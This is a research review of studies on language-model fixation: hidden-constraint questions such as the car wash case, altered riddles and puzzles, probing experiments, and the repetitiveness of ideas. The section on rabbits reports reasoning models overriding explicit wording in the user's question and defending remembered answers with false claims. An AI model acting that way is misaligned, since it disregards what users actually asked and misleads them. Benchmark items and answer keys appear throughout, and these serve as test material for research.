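GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, recognized the problem but went along with the task anyway in 44% of cases, and avoided the trap in only 27%. When the researchers followed up on cases of this kind, models could often state the relevant fact if asked without the original task. The researchers take this as evidence that models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. But the models had already recognized the problem in these cases, so the follow-up can't show that a model has the same knowledge when its reply never mentions the problem.

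### Scoring each question with and without the constraint

As the Sonar models illustrate, a model can correctly answer "drive" for the wrong reason, and none of these accuracy figures account for that. A model that always recommends driving would get full marks on the car wash question. To test whether a model responds to the constraint, an experimenter could ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that responds to the constraint should then recommend walking.

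HOB includes 141 rewrites of this kind, and average accuracy on them was only 73.9%. But the rewrites often changed more than the constraint. They differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes in wording could have affected the answers.

*The Model Says Walk* therefore introduces CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in two versions. The hidden constraint applies in the Active version, and a small edit takes it away in the Removed version, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people rated each version without seeing the other, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the best action and that action changed between the versions.

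Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version. A simple program read the choices, so no other model had to interpret the replies. The scoring uses two probabilities:

- *p*A is the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, such as driving to get the car washed.
- *p*R is the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint doesn't apply, such as driving to buy a gift card.

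*Selectivity*, *S* = *p*A − *p*R, measures how much a model's choice changes when the constraint disappears. *Balanced accuracy*, (1 + *S*)/2, is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions.

A model that always answers "drive" never misses the constraint, but it has *p*A = 1 and *p*R = 1, so its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0 and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored *p*A = 1.00 and *p*R = 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91.

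| | *p*A | *p*R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The human raters had a selectivity of 0.867. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.876, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.92. The comparison favours people, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and dropped those on which raters disagreed.

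Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Active versions alone but fourth on balanced accuracy, which also covers the versions with the constraint removed. All ten models more often applied a constraint that was absent than missed one that was present. This tendency may be related to the errors models make on riddles altered so that the plain answer is right. Selectivity counts both errors equally, though a user might not, because driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty.

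The misses were mostly in the 16 presence scenarios, where *p*A averaged 0.73 across the ten models, compared with at least 0.92 for every other type. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of its answers to presence questions and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. When the user asked whether to walk across the street to get new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every Active presence question correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96% right, so the paper's conclusion that frontier models haven't solved the car wash problem is too broad. The researchers collected these answers in July 2026, so some models may have trained on discussions of the viral question. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, says that the original example no longer works because models have learned it. But such training can hardly explain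 why Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten in Wunderlich's test, published four days after the Mastodon post.

### Prompts that ask for steps or preconditions

A prompt that makes a model more cautious will raise its score on questions where caution is right. To check whether prompts do more than that, *The Model Says Walk* tests several on CORE-100 with GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1.

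Telling the models to think step by step barely changed selectivity, by between −0.013 and +0.009. Asking them to list the conditions necessary for the goal changed it by between −0.044 and +0.027. A third prompt, which asked for the steps or resources that the goal requires, produced the only gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, an increase of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1.

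GPT-5.4 had the worst result with the precondition prompt. Its *p*A rose by only 0.004 while its *p*R rose by 0.049, so it applied absent constraints more often and hardly improved at detecting real ones. It still got more than half of the presence questions wrong, and listing preconditions should have helped with those. This conflicts with the paper's explanation that *p*A changed little because the model was already near the maximum.

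This is hard to reconcile with Jo's rise from 0% to 85%. The models and questions differ, but the answer format may also explain the discrepancy. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that doesn't reason before replying lists the preconditions too late to affect its choice. DeepSeek R1 does reason first, and it had the only confirmed gain. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against prompts that get a model to write out the preconditions before it answers.

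The precondition prompt had looked much better on HOB, where it raised the share of questions GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. *The Model Says Walk* presents its prompting results as a warning that apparent fixes can disappear once researchers also test questions without the constraint. The warning is justified for Llama 4 Scout, whose overall score rose from 51.2% to 57.8% while its score on questions with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

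GPT-5.4, by contrast, improved both on the questions with a constraint (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and on those without one (from 58.9% to 70.9%). Greater caution would have lowered the score on the questions without a constraint, so caution can't explain the gain. The scenarios, answer format and grading all differ between HOB and CORE-100, and any of these differences could explain why the improvement didn't carry over.

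### A grading error

HOB allows free-form replies, so the researchers used a model, Qwen3-32B, to judge them. They gave it the question, the correct answer, the tempting answer and a description of the constraint. A separate check in *The Model Says Walk* shows that this description can cause problems.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 replies whose choices the program had already identified. GPT-5.4 graded each reply twice. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, its grades matched the program's every time. When it was also given the constraint from the Active version, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", it still graded all replies to the versions with a constraint correctly, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct replies to Removed versions as wrong.

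The judge had applied a constraint that no longer existed. This kind of grading would make almost any model look extremely over-cautious, even one that answered every question correctly.

HOB's own grading was less prone to this error, because the researchers told the judge when they had removed the constraint. The judge's verdicts on replies to those questions were still less reliable than its other verdicts. Two human graders agreed with 87% and 75% of them, compared with 89% to 97% of the rest.

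### Do models know the constraint but fail to use it?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) argue in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that a model that recommends walking still represents internally that the car has to be at the car wash. All three also worked on *The Model Says Walk*.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict something about the text from these numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a prompt was an Active or a Removed version. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios they hadn't been trained on.

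Li and colleagues then compared the probe's output with each model's preference for the correct answer and found only weak correlations, 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that both models encode the constraint but that this information has little influence on the answer.

The conclusion depends on what the probes detected. The 100 scenarios come from HOB, not from the CORE-100 set that human raters validated, although the paper calls them CORE100. HOB's rewrites often changed much of the wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting phrases such as "gift card" even if the model had not inferred where the car must be. The GPT-OSS-20B probe was already 87.5% accurate at layer 4 and only half a percentage point better at layer 20, which would be expected if it was detecting wording, since a model can register wording in early layers. A weak relation between what the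 probe detected and the model's answer would then be unsurprising, and would not show whether the model had knowledge it failed to use.

Li and colleagues also used a method called *patching*. They ran a prompt that stated the constraint outright, saved one of the activations, and inserted it while the model processed the Active version. The average score in favour of the correct answer, on the same logarithmic scale as the distance experiment, rose from 1.4 to 7.8 in Qwen3-14B but barely changed in GPT-OSS-20B.

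The Qwen3-14B result is the best evidence in the paper. The average score on the Removed versions fell by only 0.84, whereas a patch that simply carried over an answer such as "drive" should have pushed them strongly toward the wrong answer. So Qwen3-14B apparently can use information about the constraint selectively when given it. But the activation came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so the result doesn't show whether the model had worked it out for itself on the original question.

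The GPT-OSS-20B result is less clear than Li and colleagues suggest. They measured the probabilities of an immediate answer, before the model could write any reasoning. When the model wrote a full reply, stating the constraint raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%. The model evidently can use the constraint, and Li and colleagues may have measured too early in the patching experiment to detect this.

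### Doubts about the thinking-mode results

Li and colleagues also report that models become much more over-cautious when they reason at length. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on Removed versions fell from 60% to 4% when it was given the smallest reasoning budget. If this were right, reasoning would make models worse at telling whether a constraint applies.

The grading is a good reason for doubt. Qwen3-32B judged every reply, using the grading prompt from the earlier work on HOB. If the judge saw the original constraint when it graded the Removed versions, it would have marked correct answers as wrong, just as GPT-5.4 did in the check on CORE-100.

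Some of the figures can't be right in any case. With the largest reasoning budget, the reported accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on Removed versions is −2%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 76% to 17%, even though, as Li and colleagues note, the budget setting has no effect on that model. Extra reasoning can't explain the fall, because R1 reasons before answering whatever the setting. A fault in the grading or a change in how they collected the replies could explain it.

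The same doubt applies to their results on prompts. They report that telling Claude Opus 4.6 to think step by step lowered its accuracy on Removed versions by 40 percentage points. *The Model Says Walk* found a drop of about one point on CORE-100, where a program read the answers.

The two papers also disagree about GPT-5.4 without any special prompt. Li and colleagues class it as balanced, with 82% accuracy on Active versions and 79% on Removed versions. It scores 92% and 69% on CORE-100, where only Llama 4 Scout applied absent constraints more often. The CORE-100 figures deserve more trust because human raters validated the pairs and the scoring didn't depend on a judge. But the papers also use different scenarios and answer formats, and GPT-5.4 may really behave differently when it has to choose between two labelled options.

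Neither paper isolates the effect of preference tuning, because both tested only models that had already gone through post-training and neither compared a model before and after preference tuning. Li and colleagues liken over-caution to habits that other researchers attribute to RLHF, but they don't test the connection. Tang suggests that models learn to recommend walking from the many ordinary situations in which walking a short distance is sensible, which would not require preference tuning.

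Repeating the distance experiment on a base model and each later version of it would show when in training the preference for walking appears or grows.

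## Riddles altered so that the plain answer is right

Models overlook the catch in the car wash question, but they also make the opposite mistake of finding a catch in questions that don't have one.

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. Three days after a Friday is a Monday, so counting the days doesn't explain how this is possible. The solver has to realize that Friday is the horse's name. If the cowboy rides out on Monday instead, counting is enough. A solver who still brings up the horse is probably answering the original riddle.

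### People and models fail on opposite versions

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became right. In one altered riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. They put all 60 riddles, original and altered, to nine models ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

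| | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Genuine riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

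The last column comes from a separate memorization test.

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only ten percentage points. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to these riddles, the model had made the expected mistake of using wordplay or some other unusual reading.

The scores on the genuine riddles are weak evidence of whether people or models reason better, because Fascendini and colleagues dropped the eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle but gave models full credit for riddles in their training data. The altered riddles make for a fairer comparison, since neither people nor models are likely to have seen them before. People still had an advantage because they saw both kinds of riddle in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, while the models got each question on its own.

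### Remembering the riddle

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the genuine riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. A shorter opening often doesn't identify the riddle, and a longer one leaves little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text, and counted 0.8 or more as almost word for word. All nine models scored at least 0.8 on the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

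Remembering a riddle helped models solve the original but hurt them on the altered version. When a model's score for continuing a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were only 0.76 times as high. A model that would otherwise be right half the time would be right 59% of the time on the original and 43% of the time on the altered version.

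This is good evidence of fixation, because fixation on a remembered answer raises one score and lowers the other. Most other explanations would move both scores in the same direction. For example, a weaker model or a more confusing topic would lower both.

The effect is small compared with the average gap of 34 points between the two versions. The test may underestimate how much the models have memorized, since a model can learn a riddle without learning its exact words. Qwen3.5, for example, closely paraphrased many of the riddles but reproduced only one almost word for word.

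A model can remember a riddle without repeating the original answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles almost word for word, but one solved 35% of the altered versions and the other solved 86%.

### The same easy puzzle in new words

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of memory more directly by removing the famous wording. They made each of 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit.

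In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't. Each meeting takes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the difference between the other two colours would be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and no number of steps of three turns any of these into zero.

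The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now every purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it only worked through the argument for the original puzzle and found that it no longer ruled the outcome out, which doesn't prove the outcome is possible.

GPT-4o solved 75% of the original puzzles and only 20% of the trivial ones. o3, a later reasoning model, solved 88% and 74%. Human graders found leftovers from the original solutions in 38 of o1's 97 replies to the trivial puzzles, and 22 of those 38 gave a wrong answer by repeating the old solution almost exactly.

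Malek and colleagues then wrote new versions of 64 of the trivial puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons became football fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, they switch to a third team.

| Share solved, out of 64 | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
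| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new wording, by 5 to 19 points. The new wording keeps the logic and removes only the resemblance to a known puzzle, so the improvement shows that the familiar wording causes some of the errors. The Only Connect walls and the mARC-QA medical questions lacked this control.

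It also shows that many errors have another cause. GPT-4o still failed almost half of the reworded trivial puzzles. The five-point gain for o3 amounts to about three puzzles, and o3 did no worse on the trivial versions of these 64 puzzles than on the originals.

### Questions that invite a trick

People don't normally ask how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. A listener who assumes that the speaker has a reason for asking may look for a trick. The objection therefore has some merit for the nine of the 30 altered riddles in the Princeton study that ask how something is possible.

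These nine questions can't account for all of the errors, because the models got 49% of the altered riddles wrong and the nine make up only 30% of the set. At least 19 of the 49 percentage points must come from other questions. People who read the same wording usually gave the plain answer.

The trick answer still fits some altered riddles. A cowboy can ride in on a horse called Sunday and leave on a Monday, and Fascendini and colleagues accepted this answer as correct in the scoring for their main results. So the cowboy riddle, which they use to introduce the study, adds little to its error rate. Other alterations rule out the trick answer. When "has keys but can't open locks" becomes "has keys and can open locks", a model that still answers "piano" contradicts the question.

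A few answers in the key are debatable. One altered riddle asks when Christmas ends, and the only accepted answer is 25 December, although in some church calendars the season runs into January. Such questions lower the scores of both people and models, so they are unlikely to explain why the two show opposite patterns.

A model might also treat the changed word as a typo and answer the question the user apparently meant. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese. In one original, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive toward each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Scores for o1 fell from 86% on the originals to 30% on the altered problems.

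Yan and colleagues then told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal meaning. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41%, but the average gain across models was only about five points. The assurance that the problems were correct may also have discouraged the right answer on the 32 of 158 altered problems that have no solution. The experiment therefore probably understates how often models assume a typing error, though it would have to understate it greatly for that assumption to be the main explanation.

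Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, got similar gains with a longer list of rules. They told five small open models not to use memorized solutions, assume unstated information or fall back on a "standard" interpretation. The models' scores on 149 altered puzzles rose by 5 to 10 points, but only one of the five then solved more than half.

### The rabbits that could not breed

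Some models notice the altered condition and then find a reason to disregard it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a version of the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers. In the usual puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces another pair every month once it is old enough, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered puzzle, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there will only ever be one pair.

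A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be *temporarily* infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. Another prompt stated explicitly that the question was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the puzzle of moving discs between pegs). The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

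Unlike a wrong answer alone, these replies show that the model did not skip over the changed word, since it discussed the word before replacing it. Jang and colleagues call this behavior *instruction overriding* and distinguish it from cases where a model attends to only part of the question.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give a similar case. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and in the classic puzzle each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight combinations, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the altered puzzle, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one of them wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

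The model's error is partly understandable in this case, because "randomly pick the clockwise direction" is an odd thing to write and a careful human reader might also suspect a mistake. That explanation doesn't apply to "permanently infertile", which is clear.

The same paper has a better example, because its question isn't open to interpretation. In the classic version, a condemned man chooses the room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. In the altered version, the lions haven't eaten for three days. All three models still chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or too weak to hurt him. Lions can easily go three days without food, so the models defended the remembered answer with a false claim.

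Some puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* have a trick answer rather than a plain one. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet, and the intended answer is that the dog is bald. The researchers recognized that such questions were too open and rewrote 43 of them to narrow the possible answers. They changed this one to ask whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

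### Does reasoning at length help?

Extended reasoning should help if models repeat a familiar answer because they respond too quickly, but the rabbit example suggests that it can also lead a model to abandon the right answer. Jang and colleagues tested several models with reasoning off and on, using 80 altered puzzles and 16 samples per puzzle.

| Correct answers on altered puzzles | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
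|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |

GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each reply showed an understanding of the puzzle's conditions. For Qwen3-32B, this share rose from 84% to 96% with reasoning, but among those replies, the share of correct answers fell from 74% to 38%. One would expect this if the model often behaved as it did with the rabbits. But the judge only checked whether part of the reply's opening resembled the correct solution, which is a loose test of understanding.

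The 80 puzzles are variations on ten ideas, so a model that handles one idea badly can lose many points. Some of the answers are also disputable. In one puzzle, the task is to give the fewest inspections needed to find a scroll whose position is already known. The answer key lists one, but zero is also reasonable.

Jang and colleagues report losses from reasoning on altered mathematics problems as well, but these results are much less reliable. Three of the six problems they print as samples are faulty:

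- One asks for the solutions of (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9, where the six digits in the numerator must be consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 1/84 is smaller.
- A third asks for the least possible value of *a* + *b* when *b* can be any number greater than 1, so there is no least value.

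Faults like these can make reasoning look harmful, because a model that works carefully enough to find 1/84 loses the point.

Other comparisons don't show a consistent effect of reasoning. Yan and colleagues found that it made almost no difference on their altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27% without reasoning and 25% with it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21% without and 24% with. Malek and colleagues tested a separate "Thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 64 trivial puzzles. It solved 36%, while the ordinary version solved 53%. The Thinking version also scored 22 points lower on reworded versions of the puzzles, so repeating famous answers doesn't fully explain its trouble with easy questions.

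Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report the opposite, with o3 solving 60% of their altered puzzles and GPT-4o 30%. They present this as a comparison of thinking with non-thinking, but o3 is a different, newer model than GPT-4o, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Their Google and Anthropic comparisons have the same weakness and show smaller gaps of 10 and 8 points.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The Princeton study includes newer ones, and Fascendini and colleagues state that none of them used extended reasoning. But they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5, leaving the others on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro uses extended reasoning by default, that could help explain why it did so well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer than half of the altered riddles under the same conditions.

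### The clever answer is the familiar one

The model makes these errors by answering the usual version of the question instead of the altered one, as people do when they say that a kilogram of feathers weighs the same as a pound of steel. The errors don't come from excessive literalness, because a literal reading of the altered cowboy riddle gives the right answer. Naming the horse looks inventive, but it is the most familiar answer for a model trained on many copies of the riddle.

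A general habit of suspecting a catch doesn't fully explain the errors either. Claude Opus 4.6 got 65% of the altered riddles wrong, compared with 18% of cases where it applied a constraint that wasn't there on CORE-100, the set of everyday scenarios with and without a hidden constraint. The tests differ in other ways, such as CORE-100 offering only two options, but the gap is consistent with the evidence that famous wording contributes to the errors.

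None of these studies compares a base model with its later versions. Text prediction alone could produce the error, because a passage that begins like the cowboy riddle nearly always ends with the horse. Jang and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning, but admit they haven't identified which part of it would be responsible. The models they call "base" had already been through post-training.

Preference tuning might even discourage this mistake. People solved 80.5% of the altered riddles, so raters who work out the answer for themselves should usually prefer the plain one. A rater who only compares two finished replies might instead prefer a neat explanation, such as the horse called Sunday, which Fascendini and colleagues themselves decided to accept.

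## Repeated ideas in open-ended tasks

Many requests, such as those for a story, a new product or uses for a brick, have many good answers. A model that compares time to a river in forty answers out of fifty is not wrong, unlike one that still answers with the horse's name after the cowboy riddle has changed. Repetition on these open-ended tasks counts as fixation only if the model passed over a better idea, and most studies measure how varied the ideas are without measuring how good they are.

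### Counting ideas

Suppose a model answers the same request ten times. Eight answers contain the same idea, and the other two contain one new idea each. Calling this "three ideas" would overstate the variety, because one idea dominates. The *effective number of ideas* corrects for this. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that contain idea *i*, then

effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

The quantity in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and grows as they spread out. Here it is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64, and exp(0.64) is about 1.9. The ten answers are therefore slightly less varied than ten answers split evenly between two ideas.

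This calculation requires someone to decide which answers contain the same idea, which is hard if one proposes a smart kettlebell and another a smart jump rope. The *Vendi score* counts similar ideas as partly the same. It uses a table of the similarities between all *n* answers, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing the table by *n* makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, and these eigenvalues replace the shares in the formula. For two answers with similarity *s*, they are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two unrelated answers score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.7 score about 1.5.

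| Ten answers | Effective number of ideas | Vendi score if different ideas have a similarity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All the same idea | 1 | 1 |
| Eight the same, two others | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Five each of two ideas | 2 | 1.5 |
| All different | 10 | 3.2 |

The bottom row shows how much depends on the similarities. Researchers usually get them from an *embedding model*, such as E5 from the *Only Connect* study. These models turn text into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, that reflect wording as well as meaning. Deng and colleagues found a similarity of 0.71 between a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37. Language models phrase their ideas more uniformly than people do, so these scores can overstate how repetitive their ideas are.

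### The same metaphor from many models

The best-known study of this repetition, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), uses embeddings to measure how similar answers are. It took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which it reports in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

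Responses from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and may share much of their training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. They had a language model label the ideas in answers from 43 of the original models, and found a median similarity of 0.70 between answers with different ideas. A fifth of these pairs scored above 0.8. The lowest average similarities between models in *Artificial Hivemind* are therefore about what one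 would expect from answers with different ideas.

Some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that answers to the same request have a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers known to contain different ideas. This ratio is rough because Jiang and colleagues generally averaged the similarities for each request before counting, so the two figures may not be comparable.

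The two teams also disagree about which metaphors models use for time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions and saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. But Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the answers of the 43 models and found the river in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. In 750 answers from 15 other models, the river appeared in 81%.

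This corrects the description of the answers, but they are still repetitive. The effective number of metaphors in the 750 answers was 6.2, but some models had offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, it was 1.9, about the same as in the example of eight identical ideas out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other topics, and the answers about time were among the least varied.

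People might choose the river just as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues did not collect answers from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without human answers for comparison, the frequency of the river metaphor shows that models repeat themselves, but not that they do so more than people.

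*Artificial Hivemind* also tests whether the reward models used in preference tuning give similar scores to equally good answers. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and the reward models' scores agreed less with the average ratings on answers of similar quality than on the full set. If a reward model arbitrarily scores one of two equally good answers higher, training on its scores could make the other one rarer.

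However, correlations usually fall when the ratings being compared cover a narrower range, even if the reward model is just as accurate. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reward models have a particular problem in these cases. It also doesn't show that they prefer the more familiar answer.

### Borrowed personas and revised lists

Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and had GPT-4o do the same in 99 separate sessions. Both gave ideas one at a time and could see their own earlier ones. To reduce the influence of wording, the researchers had a model sort every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and type of product, which allows 810 combinations. The people's 990 ideas covered 208 of these combinations, and GPT-4o's covered 89.

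The researchers then tested two possible causes of the repetition: sessions might all start with similar ideas, or each session might get stuck on its early ideas. To test the first, they compared only first ideas. On average, the first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 of the 28 categories, while those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. To test the second, they counted how many new categories each further idea added, up to a maximum of three. The average was 1.02 for both people and GPT-4o.

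A person who asks GPT-4o for ten product ideas gets a list about as varied as one a person would write. But when many people ask, their lists resemble each other. This matters when many companies in a market use the same model, though it is a different problem from one user failing to get a good idea.

A *persona*, an instruction to answer as a particular person, should help by giving each session a different starting point. Deng and colleagues expected personas of ordinary people to work better than those of famous innovators, because texts often mention famous innovators together. They compared 99 fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon, with 99 random personas, such as a quantum physicist and a father who appreciates ballet. But a persona stays in the prompt for the whole session, so it could also keep the session on one theme.

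To keep sessions from getting stuck, they used a form of step-by-step prompting. The model first lists short titles, then revises them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then describes the products. Short titles give the model less text to follow when it generates later ideas, and the revision prompt explicitly instructs it to move away from its first ideas.

| | GPT-4o: combinations covered | GPT-4o: new categories per idea | GPT-5.6 Sol: combinations covered | GPT-5.6 Sol: new categories per idea |
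|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 89 | 1.02 | 68 | 0.99 |
| Revised list | 162 | 1.35 | 144 | 1.41 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 0.99 | 172 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 0.88 | 198 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary personas and revised list | 264 | 1.07 | 263 | 1.22 |

The results largely match the predictions. Ordinary personas brought GPT-4o to the human total of 208 combinations while making each session narrower, and adding the revision step took it well past that total. The advantage of ordinary personas over entrepreneurs was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, helped much less, taking GPT-4o from 89 combinations to 97 before the text became garbled.

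The revised lists also differed from the others because the model wrote all ten ideas at once. In a further test where it wrote one idea at a time, revision still helped but added less to the effect of personas.

Revision did not make people's ideas more varied. A new group of 83 people covered 184 combinations after revising their ideas, compared with 196 for 83 people who had not revised theirs. Deng and colleagues suggest that models are better than people at following an instruction to move away from an idea. They cite an experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues in which participants borrowed from examples without realizing it, even after being told not to. But in Deng and colleagues' own experiment, the model was told to make its ideas more different from one another, while people were told to make each idea as different as possible from its first version. A person could do that for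 all ten ideas without making the list more varied.

The equal rates of 1.02 don't show that people and models get stuck for the same reason. Neither group saw an example product before starting, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model copies examples as people do.

Deng and colleagues also argue that newer models start from a narrower range of ideas, perhaps because of their post-training. The first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered only 4.2 categories on average, and a single idea already covers three. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, also newer than GPT-4o, covered 9.1, slightly more than GPT-4o's 8.7. The GPT-5.6 Sol result alone doesn't establish a trend, and its cause could lie at any stage of training.

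### Prompts that ask for unconventional ideas

Methods for helping people get past their first ideas long predate language models. Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) turned several of them into prompts in *IDEAFix*. Their 81 tasks include designing an irrigation system, improving online train tickets and promoting diversity at a university. Each task also had six versions with an added adjective that was traditional, unusual or surprising for that task and either positive or negative.

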